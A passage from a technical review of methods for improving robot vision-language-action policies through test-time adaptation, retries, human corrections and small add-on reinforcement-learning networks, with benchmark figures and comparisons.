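A VLA has billions of parameters, no equations of motion to correct, and usually no reward while it is working. One option is to adapt it through its input. In *ICI-VLA* (2026), a planner splits the instruction into subtasks and tracks the current one. Another network searches a library for a short demonstration of a similar moment. The policy receives the demonstration's images, joint positions and actions along with its own camera images, and outputs the next movement. All learned parameters stay fixed. Engineers could presumably help a robot past a step it keeps failing by adding a demonstration to the library. The benchmark tests don't quite measure this, though, because the library may already include the same kinds of tasks and objects as the tests.

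Test-time training does change some numbers in the model while the robot works. *TTT-VLA* (2026) limits the change to a latent prompt z, a small set of numbers that the policy takes as an extra input. The update is

z ← z − η∇L

where L is the error on a side task, ∇L is the direction in which changing z would increase that error fastest, and η is the step size. The side task has to be one whose right answer the robot can always find out for itself. *TTT-VLA* uses the robot's own state, which its sensors report. Because the model learned the side task and the movements together, a prompt that improves one should also improve the other.

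Other versions use VLAs that generate an image of how the scene should look after the next few actions. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains on the difference between that image and what the cameras show a moment later. It samples several actions at each step and skips the update when they differ widely.

Updating during the task is difficult because each update changes the robot's next actions, and therefore the images used to judge that update. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that careless updating can make performance worse. In simulation, adapting a single prompt to four pick-and-place tasks at once lowered average success from 64.1% to 63.3%, while adapting a separate prompt for each task raised it to 66.1%.

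VANE therefore updates a copy of the prompt while the old prompt keeps controlling the robot. Both versions then predict what the cameras will show next. The copy takes over only if it predicts the most relevant parts of the scene better, does no worse on the whole image, and does better in most of the individual comparisons. In one set of tests, the success rate was 67.5% without adaptation, 67.3% when the robot accepted every update, and 69.0% with the check.

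Adapting raised the full system's score only from 70.7% to 71.2%, so most of the headline gain of 3.2 percentage points over an earlier form of test-time training came from a better prompt design during ordinary training. With a second simulated robot, one of four variants got slightly worse. The check also measures only how well the model predicts images, not whether the robot will complete the task.

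### Retrying after a failure

A robot that has just failed has better evidence about what to change. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, use it in a method called Failure-Aware Retry. This does briefly train the policy, but only for ten small steps between attempts:

1. After a failed attempt, a value function estimates how promising each moment was. FAR marks the 10% of action chunks over which the estimate changed for the worst.
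2. For each marked chunk, the policy proposes 64 alternatives. FAR discards those too similar to the failed chunk or too far from it, and a critic picks the best 8 of the rest.
3. Ten training steps make the alternatives more likely and the failed chunk less likely. This takes between 1.5 and 3 seconds.
4. The arm returns to its starting position, but the objects stay where the failed attempt left them. The robot tries again, with small random nudges added to its movements.

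In one example, the gripper pushed a can away instead of grasping it. The value function located the problem at the moment of contact, and the second attempt succeeded.

In simulation, the robot had up to five attempts. On average, FAR succeeded 17.6 percentage points more often than the original policy did with a single attempt. Much of that gain came from the extra attempts. On one group of tasks, the original policy succeeded 47.0% of the time, plain retrying 59.1% and FAR 63.4%. On another group, the figures were 52.2%, 64.9% and 70.9%. The random nudges also helped. Across six test settings, plain retrying averaged 68.3%, retrying with nudges alone 72.0%, and the full method 74.9%. Training the policy only to avoid the failed actions, without showing it better ones, lowered the average to 61.3%.

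On a real arm, FAR raised the success rate by 11.7 percentage points over the original policy, or seven more successes in 60 runs. The tasks were closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and pouring tea, with 20 runs each. A person had to judge each attempt because FAR has no failure detector. Hao and colleagues tested it only on small policies trained for a single task, so it may behave differently on a VLA. They also say that exploration during retries needs to be safer.

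The recordings of successful retries can also feed later training, which turns a one-off rescue into a lasting improvement.

### When the scene changes halfway through

FAR responds only after an attempt fails, but a robot may also need to respond during an attempt, such as when someone moves the cup it is reaching for. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how fourteen pretrained policies handle such changes in simulation. Each of the 8,000 cases consisted of two runs of the same policy from the same starting point. The second run replayed the first run's actions until the gripper came near the object, and then one thing changed, such as the target moving, the camera shifting or an obstacle appearing.

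Depending on the policy, between 20.8% and 56.1% of the runs that had succeeded without the change failed with it. The success rate of the best performer, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. Moving the target was the most harmful change for eleven of the fourteen policies, while new lighting usually had little effect. The policies ran with their released settings, so the benchmark mainly shows how much is left for adaptation to fix.

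Some of these failures have little to do with timing. A VLA called X-VLA succeeded 68.2% of the time with the usual camera view, 12.4% when the camera shifted partway through the task, and only 1.3% when the camera was in the new position from the start. The mid-task shift at least let it make some progress from the usual view first. This policy probably needs training on more camera angles rather than faster reactions.

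A robot halfway through a chunk of actions is working from an old image, but checking the cameras more often did not eliminate the drop in success after a change. The researchers varied the interval between checks for four policies, and at every setting the change lowered the success rate by 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points. X-VLA did much worse with frequent checks. After a change, it succeeded 10.8% of the time when it checked after every 2 actions and 39.2% when it checked after every 16.

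A fix aimed at one cause did better. When the camera images suddenly became noisy, cleaning them up before they reached X-VLA raised its success rate from 40.7% to 47.7% without retraining. Of 300 runs, the cleanup turned 33 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures.

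## Learning from human corrections

Retries and small adjustments can't give a policy a skill it lacks. If a robot never learned to separate two flattened boxes that stick together, somebody has to show it how. More demonstrations may help, but they rarely cover the robot's own mistakes. Many teams therefore let the robot work, have a person take control when it goes wrong, and train the policy on what that person does next.

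### Why copying fails over long tasks

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how far small copying errors can add up. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (a complete mistake), and the policy differs from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits. Then

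J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of an attempt. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10, or ten mistakes per attempt. If errors didn't lead to further errors, the expected number would be 0.1.

The bound grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make a first mistake and more steps to get wrong afterward. The first mistake may take the policy somewhere the expert never went, where nothing limits its error rate, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. In a 100-step task with a 0.001 chance of a first mistake at each step, about 50 steps remain on average after that mistake, which gives 100 × 0.001 × 50 = 5 mistakes. The bound is twice that.

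Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), changes where the examples come from. The policy runs, the expert supplies the right action for each situation it visits, and the policy trains again on all the data so far. For a policy with error rate ε in the situations that it visits itself, the bound is

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. With u = 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1. With u = 5, it is 0.5. (The full result for DAgger adds a term that doesn't grow with T, and needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.)

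The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because ε means something different in each formula. Matching the expert 99.9% of the time is harder in the messy situations that a half-trained policy gets into. The value of u is also small only if the expert can recover quickly. If the robot drops a glass, the expert can't undo it, so u may be close to T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. The proof for DAgger assumes a bowl-shaped training loss, which large neural networks don't have. The bounds explain why corrections should come from the robot's own mistakes, but they don't predict how often a real robot will fail.

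### Taking over from the robot

DAgger suits people badly. A driver whose steering wheel controls the car only some of the time gets confusing feedback and steers worse. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore let the person decide who is in control (HG stands for human-gated). The procedure, with the weighting that later projects added, is as follows:

1. Train a first policy on demonstrations.
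2. Run it while a person watches.
3. When the robot gets into trouble, the person takes over, steers it back to safety and then returns control.
4. Record the whole attempt, and mark which steps the person controlled.
5. Decide how much weight each part of the recording gets in training.
6. Retrain on the demonstrations and all the corrections so far.
7. Put the new policy on the robot and repeat.

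Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car weaving between parked cars. They started with 10,000 recorded steps of human driving and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the policy learned to avoid collisions and stay on the road faster and more steadily than with DAgger or demonstrations alone.

Taking over a robot arm in mid-movement is hard because the operator's controls may be in a different position from the arm. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) built motorised replica arms that follow the robot's movements. Touching a grip immediately gives the operator control of the robot's arms, torso and wheels. The parts for the two-armed version cost about $1,257.

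### Which parts of an episode to keep

The original HG-DAgger keeps only the steps that the person controlled. Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), also keeps steps that the robot controlled. It sorts the data into demonstrations, corrections, ordinary robot actions and the moments just before a person takes over. It gives corrections extra weight because they are scarce and cover the difficult situations, and gives little weight to the moments before a takeover because they probably contain the mistake.

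If the operator reacts late, the recording before the takeover may include good actions as well as bad ones, such as a good reach followed by a slightly crooked grasp and a hopeless attempt to lift. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found that the policy performed poorly both when they treated all 30 steps before each takeover as bad and when they treated everything outside a shorter window as good.

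Reinforcement learning needs a different precaution. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a small bonus reward for actions that a person took. An ordinary critic would pass some of that bonus back to the steps that led up to the takeover, so the robot would learn to get into trouble. *Q-OIL* prevents this by estimating future reward with a second critic that ignores the bonus.

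Ai and colleagues compared ways of using the recordings on two simulated tasks, with 100 corrected episodes for each method:

| Training data | Fetching a radio from a fridge | Moving strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only (starting policy) | 39.6% | 53.2% |
| Demonstrations and corrections (HG-DAgger) | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Corrections weighted up, some robot actions kept (Sirius) | 71.6% | 78.8% |
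| Everything recorded | 88.0% | 10.8% |

Training on all the data, including the robot's own actions, did almost no harm on one task but ruined performance on the other. The fridge robot used a large pretrained VLA and the strawberry robot a smaller policy, so either the task or the model could explain the difference. The simplest filter, which discards the robot's own actions, performed best on both tasks, but the test favoured it. A person decided when to take over, but a motion planner carried out the correction, probably more cleanly than a person would have. On real robots, Liu and colleagues measured a 27% gain for Sirius over the best earlier methods they tried. Discarding the robot's own actions seems a sensible default, but the best weighting for human corrections remains unsettled.

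### Corrections against more demonstrations

The same project provides the broadest evidence that corrections are worth collecting. Across eight tasks, six of them on real robots, the starting policies succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. Adding 100 demonstrations raised this to 58.3%, and adding 100 corrected episodes over four rounds raised it to 93.9%. In the longest task, preparing breakfast bowls, the robot succeeded in 1 of 25 attempts at first, 19 with the added demonstrations and 24 with the corrections.

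Most of the gain seems to come from the corrections rather than updating the policy between rounds. When the researchers collected all 100 corrected episodes from the original policy, the success rate was 80.0% on the fridge task and 89.2% on the strawberries, not far below the rates for four rounds.

When a robot gets stuck, operators usually push the task forward from that point. In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the operator instead backs the robot out to a familiar position and completes the current subtask from there. The episode then ends, because continuing would record later subtasks from situations that a person had helped to create.

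Backing out makes a demonstration longer, but it gives the policy a way to try again. Suppose a robot gets a hanger into a collar 60% of the time on each attempt and can always back out after a miss. Its chance of success within three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Backing out should also be easier to learn than insertion, because the robot can retry from many positions but must reach one particular position to finish. Operators rarely demonstrate it unprompted. In a simulated assembly task, ordinary corrections contained 3 to 10 times as much pushing forward as backing out, compared with 1 to 2 times as much under the RaC rules.

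A RaC policy trained on 5 hours of data hung up shirts in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier project, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate took 89 hours. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different robots and policies. On Hu and colleagues' robot, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as ordinary demonstrations, and it also beat HG-DAgger. However, in the simulated assembly task, RaC's successful attempts took longer than those of policies trained in other ways.

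### Corrections by language and touch

A recorded correction shows what the operator did but not why. In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) also ask the operator to explain the correction, for example by saying that the mug should stay upright on its way to the plate. A vision-language model turns the recording and the explanation into a short program. One part specifies when the correction applies, such as when the mug is near the plate, and another scores how badly the robot is violating it, such as by how far the mug tilts. The system tests the program on the recording, where the score should be worse before the operator took over than while the operator was in control. The robot keeps the program for future attempts, and the VLA itself is not changed. When the program's condition holds, the VLA proposes several action chunks and the robot carries out the one with the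 best predicted score.

On three real tasks, with three to six corrections each, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of the stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. This measure includes partial progress, so full successes were presumably rarer. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, the method reached 84% success in new arrangements after eight corrections, while a version of HG-DAgger with at least as many corrections reached 28%. The method works only for corrections about where things are, not how hard to press. It also needs the VLA to propose at least one good action. In simulation, the system predicted each action's outcome with the simulator's own physics, which no real robot can do.

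Corrections given only in words are harder for a robot to use. An ordinary VLA isn't trained to follow a correction such as "push slightly to the right", because its training instructions described tasks rather than movements. *RoboThink* (2026) uses training examples that pair the same situation with different feedback and different correct movements, so the policy can fit them only by using the feedback. The feedback comes from an AI agent watching the robot, though a person could presumably supply it too. In an earlier system by Shi and colleagues, spoken corrections improved the part of the policy that chooses the next subtask, but *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) points out that the base policy needed specially collected data.

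Physically guiding the robot suits corrections that depend on force. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), the operator gently pushes the arm while the policy keeps running, and the system records the difference between the intended and corrected movements. A small additional policy then learns these differences, also using force readings. The method improved success by over 50% on two tasks, flipping a book and fitting a belt.

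### Late, uneven and slow corrections

If a person takes over from a robot car too late, the car may learn how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of late takeovers on a simulated humanoid, using an automated expert in place of a person and equal amounts of data. HG-DAgger's reward was 4,165 when the expert reacted quickly, 3,714 with a medium delay and 3,343 with a long one.

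Experienced operators don't necessarily provide better corrections for training. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices took over a moving robot earlier than experienced operators, who gave it more time to recover on its own. Waiting is reasonable if the aim is to finish the job, but it produces worse training data.

To compensate for late corrections, the robot in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) stores its last five seconds of movement, so the operator can rewind and start the correction from an earlier point. Zhu and colleagues instead ask operators to rate afterwards, on a four-point scale, how late they were, and use the ratings to work out which actions caused the problem. In a simulated motorway drive supervised by people, this cut the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the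 road from 85% to 34%. At a simulated intersection, the share fell only from 45% to 40%.

Corrections can also be poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people, all familiar with remote control, supervise a simulated arm on three tasks. People tended to step in when progress stalled. The human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. These figures may understate the quality of the corrections because they were calculated with a learned value function, which can count a deliberate retreat of the kind that RaC encourages as lost progress. Even so, they are a good reason not to assume every correction is right.

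One method uses a bonus reward to treat human corrections as hints about where to explore, which the robot can abandon if something else earns more reward. With this method, a two-armed robot completed a bag-packing task in 50% of 30 trials, while a version that combined copying the corrections with ordinary reinforcement learning never completed it. *BEE* (2026) keeps the policy close to the operator's actions only along the directions of movement in which people's corrections agree.

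Speed is especially hard to teach through corrections. When a robot is merely slow, the operator has no obvious moment to take over, and a policy that copies corrections also copies the operator's pace, which is often slow. In the eight-person study, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than a well-trained policy would have. Reinforcement learning can reward speed directly, which is one reason methods such as RECAP, used to train the shirt-folding robot, combine corrections with practice.

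### The cost of watching

People steer the robot for a modest share of the time. In the bag-packing task and a coffee-pouring task, operators controlled the robot for between 10.7% and 25.2% of training steps, depending on the method. Ai and colleagues had three operators correct a robot hanging mugs. The operators steered for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time in the first of three rounds, and for 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7% over all three rounds.

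In the eight tasks Ai and colleagues tested, operator steering per episode fell by 72% over four rounds. They measured only steering, though, and operators still had to watch the rest of each episode. The long household tasks take about 83 seconds on average, so 100 episodes require roughly 2.3 hours of watching, plus the time to reset the scene, however little the operator steers.

Sharing one person among several robots saves less labor than the percentages suggest, because robots sometimes need help at the same time. If five robots each need help 12% of the time, at unrelated moments, two or more will need it at once about 11% of the time. A failure detector could call the person over, but it would have to do so early enough for them to make a useful correction. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit work where people can't spot danger and react quickly.

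A falling intervention rate is also an imperfect sign of progress. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a clothes-folding model, recommends it as a practical signal for when to stop collecting data. But the rate may fall because operators have come to trust the robot. Test runs without human help can show whether the robot itself has improved.

Some companies already market robots that learn from human corrections. Reimagine Robotics, founded by former leaders of Google DeepMind's Applied Robotics team, claims that workers without programming skills can show its robots a task and correct them on the spot. The claim appears in Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (August 2026), which is based on a media release. The company's robots tend 3D printers overnight at a plastics business and help to take apart used hard drives. The article doesn't report success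 rates or how many corrections a task needs, so readers can't tell how long a correction lasts.

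## Practising the failing step with a small add-on policy

A robot that plugs in a cable on half its attempts already has the skill, so it can practise the step by reinforcement learning instead of relying on more corrections. Several teams freeze the large model's parameters during practice and train only a small network on top.

Training the small network takes less robot time and far less computing power than fine-tuning the large model. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* that fine-tuning one version of OpenVLA takes up to 62.5 GB of memory on each graphics processor. If the add-on causes trouble, engineers can also switch it off, and the robot goes back to what it did before. Most of these projects fine-tune the large model on demonstrations before freezing it, though, so switching off the add-on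 removes only what the robot learned by practising.

### Fast practice with human help

Much of this work builds on HIL-SERL, the system in which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a real robot can learn a precise task in an hour or two. HIL-SERL has no large model. A small network learns each task from scratch, with a person's help:

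1. Steer the robot by hand to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. This takes around five minutes. Train a classifier on them to give the reward.
2. Record 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. Let the robot practise, and take over briefly when it gets stuck.
4. Train continuously. Half of each batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's practice.
5. Take over less often as the robot improves.

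Luo and colleagues advise human operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the critic then overestimates the robot's chances of success and training becomes unstable.

The table shows five of their twelve tasks. The imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data.

| Task | Practice | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt |
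|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 → 4.8 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 → 6.7 |
| Mounting the top panel of a shelf | 1 h | 35% | 100% | 8.9 → 2.4 |
| Fitting a car dashboard part | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 → 8.8 |
| Threading a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 → 7.2 |

HIL-SERL also reached 100% success on the other seven tasks, each after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. To assemble the whole shelf, the robot ran three policies in sequence. It succeeded in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 1 of 10 for imitation learning.

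HIL-SERL did worse in later tests with much more varied starting positions. In *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026), it averaged 5.5 successes in 30 trials over four tasks. Longer practice raised its score at picking up a cube from 0 to 27 out of 30, but at pool shots only from 1 to 13. A network trained from scratch has to learn to find and approach objects, which a VLA can already do, and this takes longer when their positions vary more. Researchers still compare other methods with HIL-SERL, for instance in *ReF-HIL* (2026), but many now start from a pretrained model.

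### Adding a correction to the base action

The simplest add-on is a residual, a correction that the robot adds to whatever the large model proposes:

a = a_base + δ, with −ξ ≤ δ ≤ ξ

Here a_base is the frozen model's action, δ is the small network's correction, and ξ is the largest correction allowed. The small network takes a_base and the camera images as input. A critic scores the combined action a, and training adjusts δ to raise that score.

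Suppose a gripper's command runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), and the base policy closes to 0.45 on a small brick that needs 0.25, so the grasp needs a correction of −0.20. If ξ, the limit on the correction, is 0.1, the gripper stops at 0.35 and still drops the brick. If ξ is 1, the untrained network can override the base policy completely, and practice starts with wild movements. Xiao and colleagues saw both problems in simulation. They suggest 0.5 for one set of simulated tasks and 0.1 for another, so engineers probably have to tune the limit for each robot.

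Their method, PLD (Probe, Learn, Distill), limits how far the robot's actions can depart from the base policy's, but adds no penalty within that limit. To keep early practice stable, it trains the critic beforehand on 50 successful runs of the base policy and includes similar successes in every batch. Even so, the success rate in simulation dropped at first, before the residual learned anything useful.

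The last step, distillation, moves the new skill into the large VLA. The base policy starts an attempt, and after a random number of steps the residual begins correcting it. The recordings therefore show how to recover from positions that the base policy reaches. The VLA then trains on the recordings of successful attempts by ordinary imitation.

For tests on a real arm, Xiao and colleagues first fine-tuned a VLA on 200 demonstrations. Within 2 hours of practice with the residual, the robot reached 100% success at both picking up a cube and inserting a peg, without human corrections. It then recorded 200 successes for distillation. The distilled VLA picked up the cube in 30 of 30 trials, while a VLA trained further on human demonstrations did so in 10 of 30, often pushing the cube into a corner where the gripper got stuck. Both VLAs inserted the peg in all 30 trials, so that task was too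 easy to show a difference between them.

In a harder test, two arms inserted a graphics card into a motherboard and removed it. The robot practised each of the four stages for up to 8 hours. After distillation, it repeated the whole cycle for an hour without help, although it sometimes needed more than one try at a stage.

Distillation leaves only one model to run, but it changes the large model. The team can therefore no longer undo the repair by switching off the add-on, and has to check the robot's other skills.

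### Giving the small network a summary

A VLA computes far more internal features than a small network can learn from in an hour. RLT, a method from Xu and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, compresses them into one short list of numbers called the RL token. During training, a second network has to reconstruct the original features from the token, which forces the token to keep most of their information. The team then freezes both the VLA and the token.

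Practice trains a critic and an actor, which is the usual name for the network that chooses actions. Both are tiny, with two or three layers of a few hundred units. The actor reads the token, the state of the robot's joints or gripper, and the VLA's proposed chunk, and outputs its own chunk of 10 actions, or 0.2 seconds of movement. Training minimises

loss = −Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

where x is what the actor can see of the situation, a is its chunk, ã is the VLA's chunk, and Q is the critic's estimate. The second term is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the two chunks, and β sets its strength.

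Suppose the critic predicts that changing one number in the chunk by d will add 0.2d to the outcome. The actor then maximises 0.2d − βd², so the best change is d = 0.1/β. With β = 1, the actor moves 0.1 away from the VLA's proposal, and with β = 0.1 it moves a full unit. The penalty thus allows a large change if the critic predicts enough benefit, whereas PLD's limit rules out a large change whatever the critic predicts. But if the critic is wrong, a weak penalty also allows a larger mistaken change.

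The actor can also get stuck copying the VLA, especially early in training, when the critic's estimates are still poor. RLT therefore withholds the VLA's proposal from the actor in half of the training examples, so the actor has to learn to produce a movement without it.

Xu and colleagues tested RLT on driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. They collected 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations for each task. The robot then practised for 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. A person decided when to hand control from the VLA to the actor, and could also correct the robot. A final round of training can teach the VLA to make the handover itself. They judged each method on 50 attempts per task at the difficult step alone, and also ran the screw and zip-tie tasks from the beginning.

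Success at the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. The VLA was already reliable with the Ethernet cable, so training made it faster there. Half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. When the plug caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which no demonstrator had done. Success was lower when the robot performed the whole task, because mistakes in the earlier steps added up.

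Removing the penalty hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method. Replacing the RL token with features from an ordinary image network halved the throughput.

### Steering the noise

Many robot policies generate actions by diffusion or a closely related method. They start from a list of random numbers, called noise, and refine it step by step into an action. Different noise can produce different actions from the same camera image. In the versions discussed here, the refinement adds no further randomness, so the same image and noise always produce the same action.

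Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, use this in a method called DSRL. A small network chooses the noise w instead of leaving it to chance:

a = π(s, w)

Here s is the situation and π is the large policy, which stays frozen. Reinforcement learning trains the small network to pick the w that leads to the most reward, treating π as part of the robot's surroundings. DSRL adds no penalty term, since every action still comes from the original policy. It also doesn't need access to π's parameters, so a customer could in principle use it on a company's closed model.

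In the first real-world test, a robot had to put a cube in a bowl using a policy trained on only 10 demonstrations. About 40 practice attempts raised its success from 2 out of 10 to 9 out of 10. A standard method that learned from scratch with the same demonstrations scored 0, even with human corrections. An add-on policy then steered π0, a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters. After 80 practice attempts, π0 turned on a toaster in 18 of 20 trials, up from 5. After 65, it put a spoon on a plate in 19 of 20, up from 15.

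The frozen policy also limits what DSRL can learn. If a policy trained on very uniform demonstrations produces nearly the same grasp whatever the noise, there is no better grasp to choose. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell in advance how much a given policy can improve.

### Practising one step of a long task

A robot has to get every step of a long task right, so one weak step can cause most of the failures. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time and a sixth succeeds 40% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 0.95⁵ × 0.4 = 31% of the time. Raising the sixth step to 90% would increase that to about 70%, while perfecting the other five would increase it only to 40%.

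Reinforcement learning on the whole task spends most of its time repeating steps that already work. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) finds the same weakness in earlier methods that use human help. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PARTS, which trains a separate residual for each weak step and leaves the rest of the task to the frozen VLA. RLT also concentrates on a difficult step, but its actor keeps control until the end of the attempt. PARTS hands control back to the VLA, so it can repair a step that occurs several times.

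A person first watches the robot fail and writes a short specification for each weak step. In one task, the robot sorts ten Lego bricks by colour, and the VLA often drops them because it trained on larger bricks. The specification covers:

- when the correction applies (the open gripper is just above a brick)
- what it may change (only how far the gripper closes, by at most 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1)
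- what counts as success (the brick rises at least 5 cm and stays in the gripper for a second)
- how to set up the next attempt (lower the brick, let go and open the gripper)

AI coding agents turn this into ordinary programs that switch the residual on and off, give the reward and reset the scene. An untrained residual outputs zero, so practice starts from the VLA's own behaviour. The residual's training loss is

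loss = −λ_Q Q(s, û) + λ₊‖û − u‖² + λ₋‖û‖²

where û is the correction that the network now proposes, u is the correction it made in a recorded attempt, and the λs are weights. The first term seeks a high score from the critic. The second applies only to successful attempts and keeps the network close to what worked. The third is optional and applies only to failed attempts, where it pulls the correction back towards zero and hence towards the VLA.

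Practising one step in isolation makes the starting positions too alike, and the residual may learn a correction that suits only those positions. PARTS therefore sometimes trains new networks on all the successes so far and a sample of the failures, then continues practising with the new networks. When Su and colleagues skipped this retraining on the hardest task, the success rate fell.

They evaluated each task on 20 complete attempts. After 29 minutes of practice, a robot that moves a cable from one router to another succeeded 19 times, up from 10, and its average time for a success fell from 35.8 to 20.1 seconds. After 17 minutes of practice, the Lego robot sorted 82% of its bricks before time ran out, up from 54%. The hardest task was putting two earbuds into their case, where success quadrupled. The published averages imply a rise from about 10% to 40%, which is still too low for a robot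 at work. (The headline figure for the two-armed robot, 32% to 61%, averages the earbud success rate with the share of bricks sorted.)

### Comparing the methods

EXPO-FT, from Dong and colleagues, trains a small add-on network while also fine-tuning the VLA. The add-on proposes limited edits to the VLA's action chunks, and a critic picks the best chunk from the originals and the edited versions. Because the VLA changes too, switching off the add-on doesn't restore the robot's original behaviour. People correct the robot during practice. On eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg and pocketing a pool ball, average success rose from 20.5 to 30 out of 30 after 19.1 minutes of robot data. HG-DAgger, which only copies corrections, reached 22.1. A policy that failed one time in 20 would have a 21% chance of passing 30 trials in a row, but luck is unlikely to explain perfect scores on all eight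 tasks.

| Method | What trains | What stays frozen | What keeps it near the base policy | Robot practice | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Small policy from scratch | Image encoder | No base policy | 1–6 h | Memory card: 100%, against 29% for imitation |
| PLD | Residual, then the VLA | VLA, until distillation | Limit on the correction | Up to 2 h (one arm), up to 8 h per stage (two arms) | Cube: 30/30, against 10/30 with more human data |
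| RLT | Small actor and critic | VLA and RL token | Penalty on distance | 15 min–5 h | Screw: 20% → 65% |
| DSRL | Network that picks the noise | Diffusion policy | Actions come from the base policy | 40–150 attempts | Toaster: 5/20 → 18/20 |
| PARTS | One residual per weak step | VLA | Limit, and pull towards past successes | 17 min (Lego), 29 min (cable) | Cable: 10/20 → 19/20 |
| EXPO-FT | Edit network and VLA | Nothing large | Limit on the edits | 14–35 min | Flower into a bottle: 14/30 → 30/30 |

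The scores in the last column aren't comparable across methods, because the tasks, robots and starting policies differ. In direct comparisons, each method does best in the tests run by its own developers. DSRL scored 19.0 out of 30 in Dong and colleagues' tests, barely above the starting policy's 18.8. PLD failed to learn Xu and colleagues' Ethernet task. On the cable task, Su and colleagues gave every method the same amount of robot time. PARTS scored 19 out of 20, RLT 14, DSRL 13 and EXPO-FT 4, while the unmodified VLA scored 10.

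The most striking result is EXPO-FT's fall from perfect scores to below its starting point. Su and colleagues suspect that updating the VLA from rare rewards damaged skills that already worked, such as unplugging the cable. But they also ran EXPO-FT without the human corrections it normally uses, which may have accounted for much of its earlier success. RLT and DSRL differ by only one trial, and even RLT's four-trial lead over the VLA could easily be luck.

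The evidence for freezing the model is therefore suggestive but not decisive. The case for practising only the weak step seems stronger, because both the arithmetic and the cable result support it.

### Where practice stalls

The add-on policy needs some successes to learn from. If the base policy succeeds 1% of the time, 100 attempts have a 37% chance of all failing, and the critic will then have learned only to predict failure. Dong and colleagues add demonstrations until the VLA succeeds about 40% of the time before they start practice. The weak steps in PARTS all had success rates above 25% at the start. A robot that has never opened a case probably needs demonstrations or corrections before it practises.

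A reward that comes only at the end of a long task makes learning harder, even when the robot sometimes succeeds, because the critic learns by passing value back from each decision to the one before it. At 50 actions per second, a 10-second insertion involves 500 decisions, but choosing 10 actions at a time reduces this to 50. HIL-SERL and PLD choose one action at a time, and Xu and colleagues blame the longer chain of decisions for both methods' failure on the Ethernet task. HIL-SERL had also worked at 10 actions per second in its original tests, inside a box that limited where the arm could go. Rewarding each step of the task separately shortens the chain further, but something must judge each step correctly. In PARTS, a person had to check the rewards for seating an earbud, because an earbud resting on its case looks much like one that is properly seated.

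Resets can take longer than the practice. A hundred 10-second attempts produce 17 minutes of robot data, but if a person needs 30 seconds to restore the scene each time, the resets add 50 minutes. In one of Xu and colleagues' Ethernet runs, 5 minutes of data took about 40 minutes to collect. The robot can reset some tasks itself, by putting a brick back on the table or unplugging the graphics card it has just inserted, but it couldn't pull a seated earbud out of its case or retrieve one from the floor. The short practice times in the table mostly leave out this labour and the hours of demonstrations beforehand.

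An add-on also depends on the VLA it was trained with. If the team retrains the VLA, its features and proposed actions change, and the add-on may start correcting errors that the VLA no longer makes. Each add-on would presumably need new tests, and perhaps more practice, after every update. This is manageable for one add-on, but a robot with dozens of repaired steps would need dozens of small networks, each with its own rule for when to take over.

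## Updating a shared model from the experience of many robots

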